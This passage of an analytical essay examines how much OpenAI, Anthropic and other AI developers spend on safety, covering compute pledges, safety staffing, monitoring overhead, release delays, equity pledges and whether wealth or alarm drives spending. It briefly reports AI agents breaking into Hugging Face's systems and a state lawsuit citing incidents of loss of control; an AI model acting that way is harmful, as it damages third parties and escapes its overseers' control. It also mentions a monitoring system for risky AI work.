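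In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the promise as covering AI safety in general, and it had said in the original announcement that many teams would contribute. If all safety work counts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise, because it has never published a total for that work. The four-year period also doesn't end until July 2027. By then the promised amount will be such a small share of OpenAI's compute that the company could reach it without giving safety a higher priority than it did in 2023.

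### Safety staff at OpenAI

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get compute. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who left afterwards, including the cofounder John Schulman. The total number of safety staff may have fallen by less than this list suggests, because OpenAI reassigned the remaining team members within the company and the list doesn't include new hires. Still, OpenAI broke up its best-known safety team in a year when its annualized revenue tripled, which the growth models would not lead anyone to expect.

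OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published in November, says that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September 2026. New hires and researchers who moved from other work both contributed. Safety gained more workweeks than any other major research area, but its share of the total could still have fallen if smaller areas grew faster in percentage terms.

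Workweeks also leave out the AI agents that now do part of the research. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. If safety researchers use agents less than their colleagues, safety's share of workweeks overstates its share of resources. Anthropic's July figures raise the opposite possibility, since safety may have received a larger share of the compute for AI-driven research than of all research compute.

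OpenAI has disclosed one other large safety cost. In August 2026 it said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of whatever it covers, and that it would not bill customers for this (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The system would use about 2 percent of OpenAI's total computing if it covered a tenth of the company's other computing, and about 9 percent if it covered half. OpenAI has not published what share of its computing the system covers, although by November it was monitoring its most advanced models in most settings where employees or customers use them.

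Unlike the compute promised in 2023, the compute used for monitoring grows with the company. Its share of total compute would also rise if agents took over more of the work that needs monitoring. But that would happen because the company was doing more risky work, whether or not its owners had become richer.

OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which funds independent alignment research. Investors had valued the company at $852 billion by June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so the commitment equals about $1 for every $114,000 of its valuation.

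### What the other developers publish

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to publish any figure for safety's share of their compute, staff or spending. All three have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and how they would respond to them. Google DeepMind also keeps a public index of its research papers. Neither the frameworks nor the index includes a safety budget that outsiders could compare with revenue.

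Choosing which total to compare safety spending with would be harder for Google, Meta and xAI than for Anthropic. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX owns xAI. A good year for advertising could lower safety spending as a share of Google's revenue without any change in its AI research.

The missing figures are not very hard to collect. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list ways for companies to track how AI is changing their research. They consider researcher headcount and how companies distribute compute relatively easy to measure, and how researchers divide their time somewhat harder. They suggest that outsiders start by estimating headcount and compute from public sources. Labeling remains a problem because two companies could report the same research under different headings.

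### Counting publications

Without budget figures, researchers can still count what the companies publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Finke used a Google language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, AI capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one. Finke then fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's publications over time.

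Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke found Anthropic's fall the most surprising result and thought its reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. He called OpenAI's rise the rational response to more powerful models. That explanation doesn't fit Anthropic, whose share fell while its models also became much more powerful.

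The samples are small. OpenAI averages about six posts a year, so a single post typically changes the year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke notes that the three companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly do. Rounding also discards information, since a title with a 45 percent chance of being about safety counts as zero even if safety is its most likely topic.

A more serious problem is that companies publish different kinds of work at different rates. Suppose a company carries out 90 capability projects a year and publishes 9 of them, and carries out 10 safety projects and publishes 8. To outsiders, safety seems to be 47 percent of its research, when it is 10 percent. If the company then publishes 18 of its capability projects instead of 9, the apparent share drops to 31 percent, although the mix of its research has not changed. Finke suggests that something like this may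 have happened at Anthropic as the people who build its products became more vocal.

A reader commenting on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had missed. Finke agreed that a new version should include it. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share, and that all three companies keep most of their work on improving language models secret. That reader doubted that anyone could answer Finke's question from public data.

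The study therefore gives little information about spending. Because the blog is missing, the fall at Anthropic isn't good evidence even of what the company published.

### Delays as safety spending

Delays count as safety spending in the growth models, although no budget records them. By this measure, safety spending rose sharply in 2026.

By July, OpenAI had already paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. Later that summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier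 AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company has since held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and made its safety requirements stricter, which slows releases.

The direct cost of the two-week pause was probably small. Two weeks is 3.8 percent of a year, so even if half OpenAI's compute had stood idle, the loss would have been 1.9 percent of a year's capacity. OpenAI used some of the time for smaller training jobs and tests of its safeguards, which reduces the loss further. The sales OpenAI lost because better models arrived later could be worth much more, but nobody outside the company has the figures to estimate them.

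Dario Amodei's account suggests that Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models by roughly four months. He said the company first had them in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefense. Thezvi reproduced the account, which comes from Amodei's reply to a critic.

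Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If an earlier general release would have raised revenue by 10 percent for four months (an invented figure), the delay cost about $1.1 billion, three times the company's estimated spending on safety compute in that half-year. The true cost could be much lower, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity and may not have been able to serve many more customers. Amodei thought the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead over competitors, and he gave this more weight than the lost revenue.

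Amodei also listed smaller sacrifices. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise looser rules. The company also refuses to sell to businesses under Chinese control. Amodei was defending his company's record, so he had good reason to choose costly examples, but both policies probably did cost it sales.

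The cost of other Anthropic delays is harder to estimate. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer and reassigned engineers. When OpenAI announced its pause in mid-August, Anthropic was still saying it saw no need to slow down.

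Some of these delays would make sense for a company that cared only about profit. An AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and scares away customers, so holding it back can be ordinary quality control. The planner in the growth models acts for everyone's benefit, so a delay resembles the planner's choice only to the extent that it goes beyond what the company's own interest would justify.

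A delay by one company also improves safety less, relative to its cost, than a planner's decision to slow everyone down, because some of the company's customers go to rivals, which gain money and time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's faster pace in August. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that he believed broader interventions were necessary.

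### Withdrawing a promise to pause

In February 2026, while it was delaying the release of Mythos, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, and withdrew a promise that might have forced it to stop altogether. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, said the new version abandoned the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

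The dispute is partly about what counts as a sacrifice. A promise to pause costs a company nothing until it has to keep it, so Anthropic did not reduce its safety spending in February by withdrawing its promise. But it did reduce how much it was bound to give up in a future emergency. The delays since then have been at its leaders' discretion.

Growth made Anthropic's old promise to pause more expensive to keep. Stopping sales for a month would have cost 14 times as much in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Pausing only training would cost less at first, but a larger company would still put more future revenue at risk by doing so. Stopping work at a mine likewise cost more when metal prices rose. The growth models suggest that richer leaders would mind the loss less, but Anthropic's leaders, who were far richer in February 2026 than a year earlier, chose to remain free to decide whether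 to pause.

That doesn't show how much they care about extra revenue. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays among the leading developers. Outsiders can't easily tell this belief from a simple wish to win, since both lead the company to avoid long pauses however rich it gets.

### Giving away equity

The people who own AI companies may spend more on safety than the companies do. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged to donate shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their donations.

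At the price of Anthropic's November share sale, the founders' stake was worth nearly $150 billion, so their pledges come to almost $120 billion. Even if only a tenth of that went to AI safety and recipients spent it over ten years, they would have about $1.2 billion a year. Anthropic is spending on safety compute at a rate of about $710 million a year, so donations could become the larger source of money for safety.

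Anthropic has also contributed 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to thezvi. If that means 5 percent of all existing shares, the gift was worth about $55 billion at the offering price. Unlike OpenAI's fixed promise of compute, the fund's stake can grow in value with the company. But a fixed percentage of the company has a wealth elasticity of one. To produce the rising share that the growth models predict, Anthropic would have to give away a larger percentage as it became more valuable.

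An 80 percent pledge leaves the seven founders with an average of about $4 billion each. If extra money matters less and less to them, they could also raise the percentage as their shares gain value, with little change to their daily lives. Doing so would be some of the clearest evidence for the growth models' reasoning, provided the additional money went to safety.

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth around $130 billion. At the June 2026 valuation, the same percentage would be worth about $220 billion, though newly issued shares have probably reduced the foundation's stake. The foundation said it would start by committing $25 billion to health research and technical work on making society resilient to AI. Only the technical work is close to safety spending, and the announcement did not specify its share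 of the money.

Money committed to public benefit can also go to things other than safety. Anthropic's prospectus includes a $200 million commitment to work with governments on how AI is changing economies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That work may be worthwhile, but studying the job market doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

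Pledged shares also take time to become safety work. Donors have to sell them, and recipients then have to find researchers, many of whom already work for AI companies. A fund that holds a developer's shares has a conflict of interest, because its assets might lose value if it paid for a campaign that led to strict limits on training.

### Separating wealth from alarm

Between 2023 and 2026, AI developers became much richer, their models became more dangerous, incidents multiplied and governments took more interest. Any of these changes could have raised safety spending. The companies themselves cite danger as their reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for the August slowdown. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and early tests then suggested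 that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

The timing supports that explanation. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in a year when its revenue tripled. Its safety workweeks grew much faster after the Hugging Face incident than before it. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Nothing in the company's finances that summer would explain such a sudden change.

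Political pressure also grew, which makes the later decisions harder to interpret. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that letting four outside organizations examine its models and safeguards supports its commitments under a White House accord. California sued the company the same week, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. A company facing a lawsuit has good reasons to spend more on safety, regardless of how much its founders value extra consumption.

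Alarm may still affect rich companies more. A developer with little cash might not survive a long pause, while one worth $852 billion can miss a release and carry on. If so, safety spending rises after an incident by an amount that depends on the developer's wealth. Comparing how developers of different wealth respond to the same alarming news would help test this.

The Hugging Face incident could provide such a comparison, because every major developer learned of it at about the same time. If each reported its monthly safety compute for 2026, outsiders could see whether the richer ones increased it more after the incident. They would have to account for how dangerous each developer's models were, and for OpenAI's added reason to react because the accident was its own.

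OpenAI could make part of this easier to judge by publishing its safety workweeks for each month. A 77 percent increase over eight months could mean steady growth of 7.4 percent a month, or growth of 2 percent a month through July and about 25 percent a month in August and September. The second pattern would be hard to attribute to a gradual rise in wealth. Total research workweeks for the same months would show whether safety's share of research also rose.

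Another comparison is between employees of the same company. Two researchers there know the same things about its models, but the one who joined a year earlier may own shares worth several times as much. If richer employees donate a larger percentage of their wealth to safety, or move to safety teams more often, fear alone can't explain the difference. But people who joined Anthropic early may have cared more about safety to begin with, so it would be better to follow each person as the value of their shares changes.

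A fall in an AI developer's share price would be as informative as a rise. If investors lost confidence and the company's value halved while its AI systems stayed equally dangerous, the growth models imply that its leaders would spend a smaller fraction of their resources on safety. If alarm about the danger matters more than wealth, that fraction should hold steady, at least until the company runs short of cash.

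Chan and colleagues propose that governments build systems for companies to confidentially report data such as the distribution of compute, perhaps for release as industry-wide totals. Those totals would help a government judge whether safety work was keeping up. They would be much less useful for telling whether wealth or alarm drives safety spending, which requires comparing companies and months. For that, outside researchers would need each company's monthly figures, perhaps under the confidentiality rules that auditors accept.
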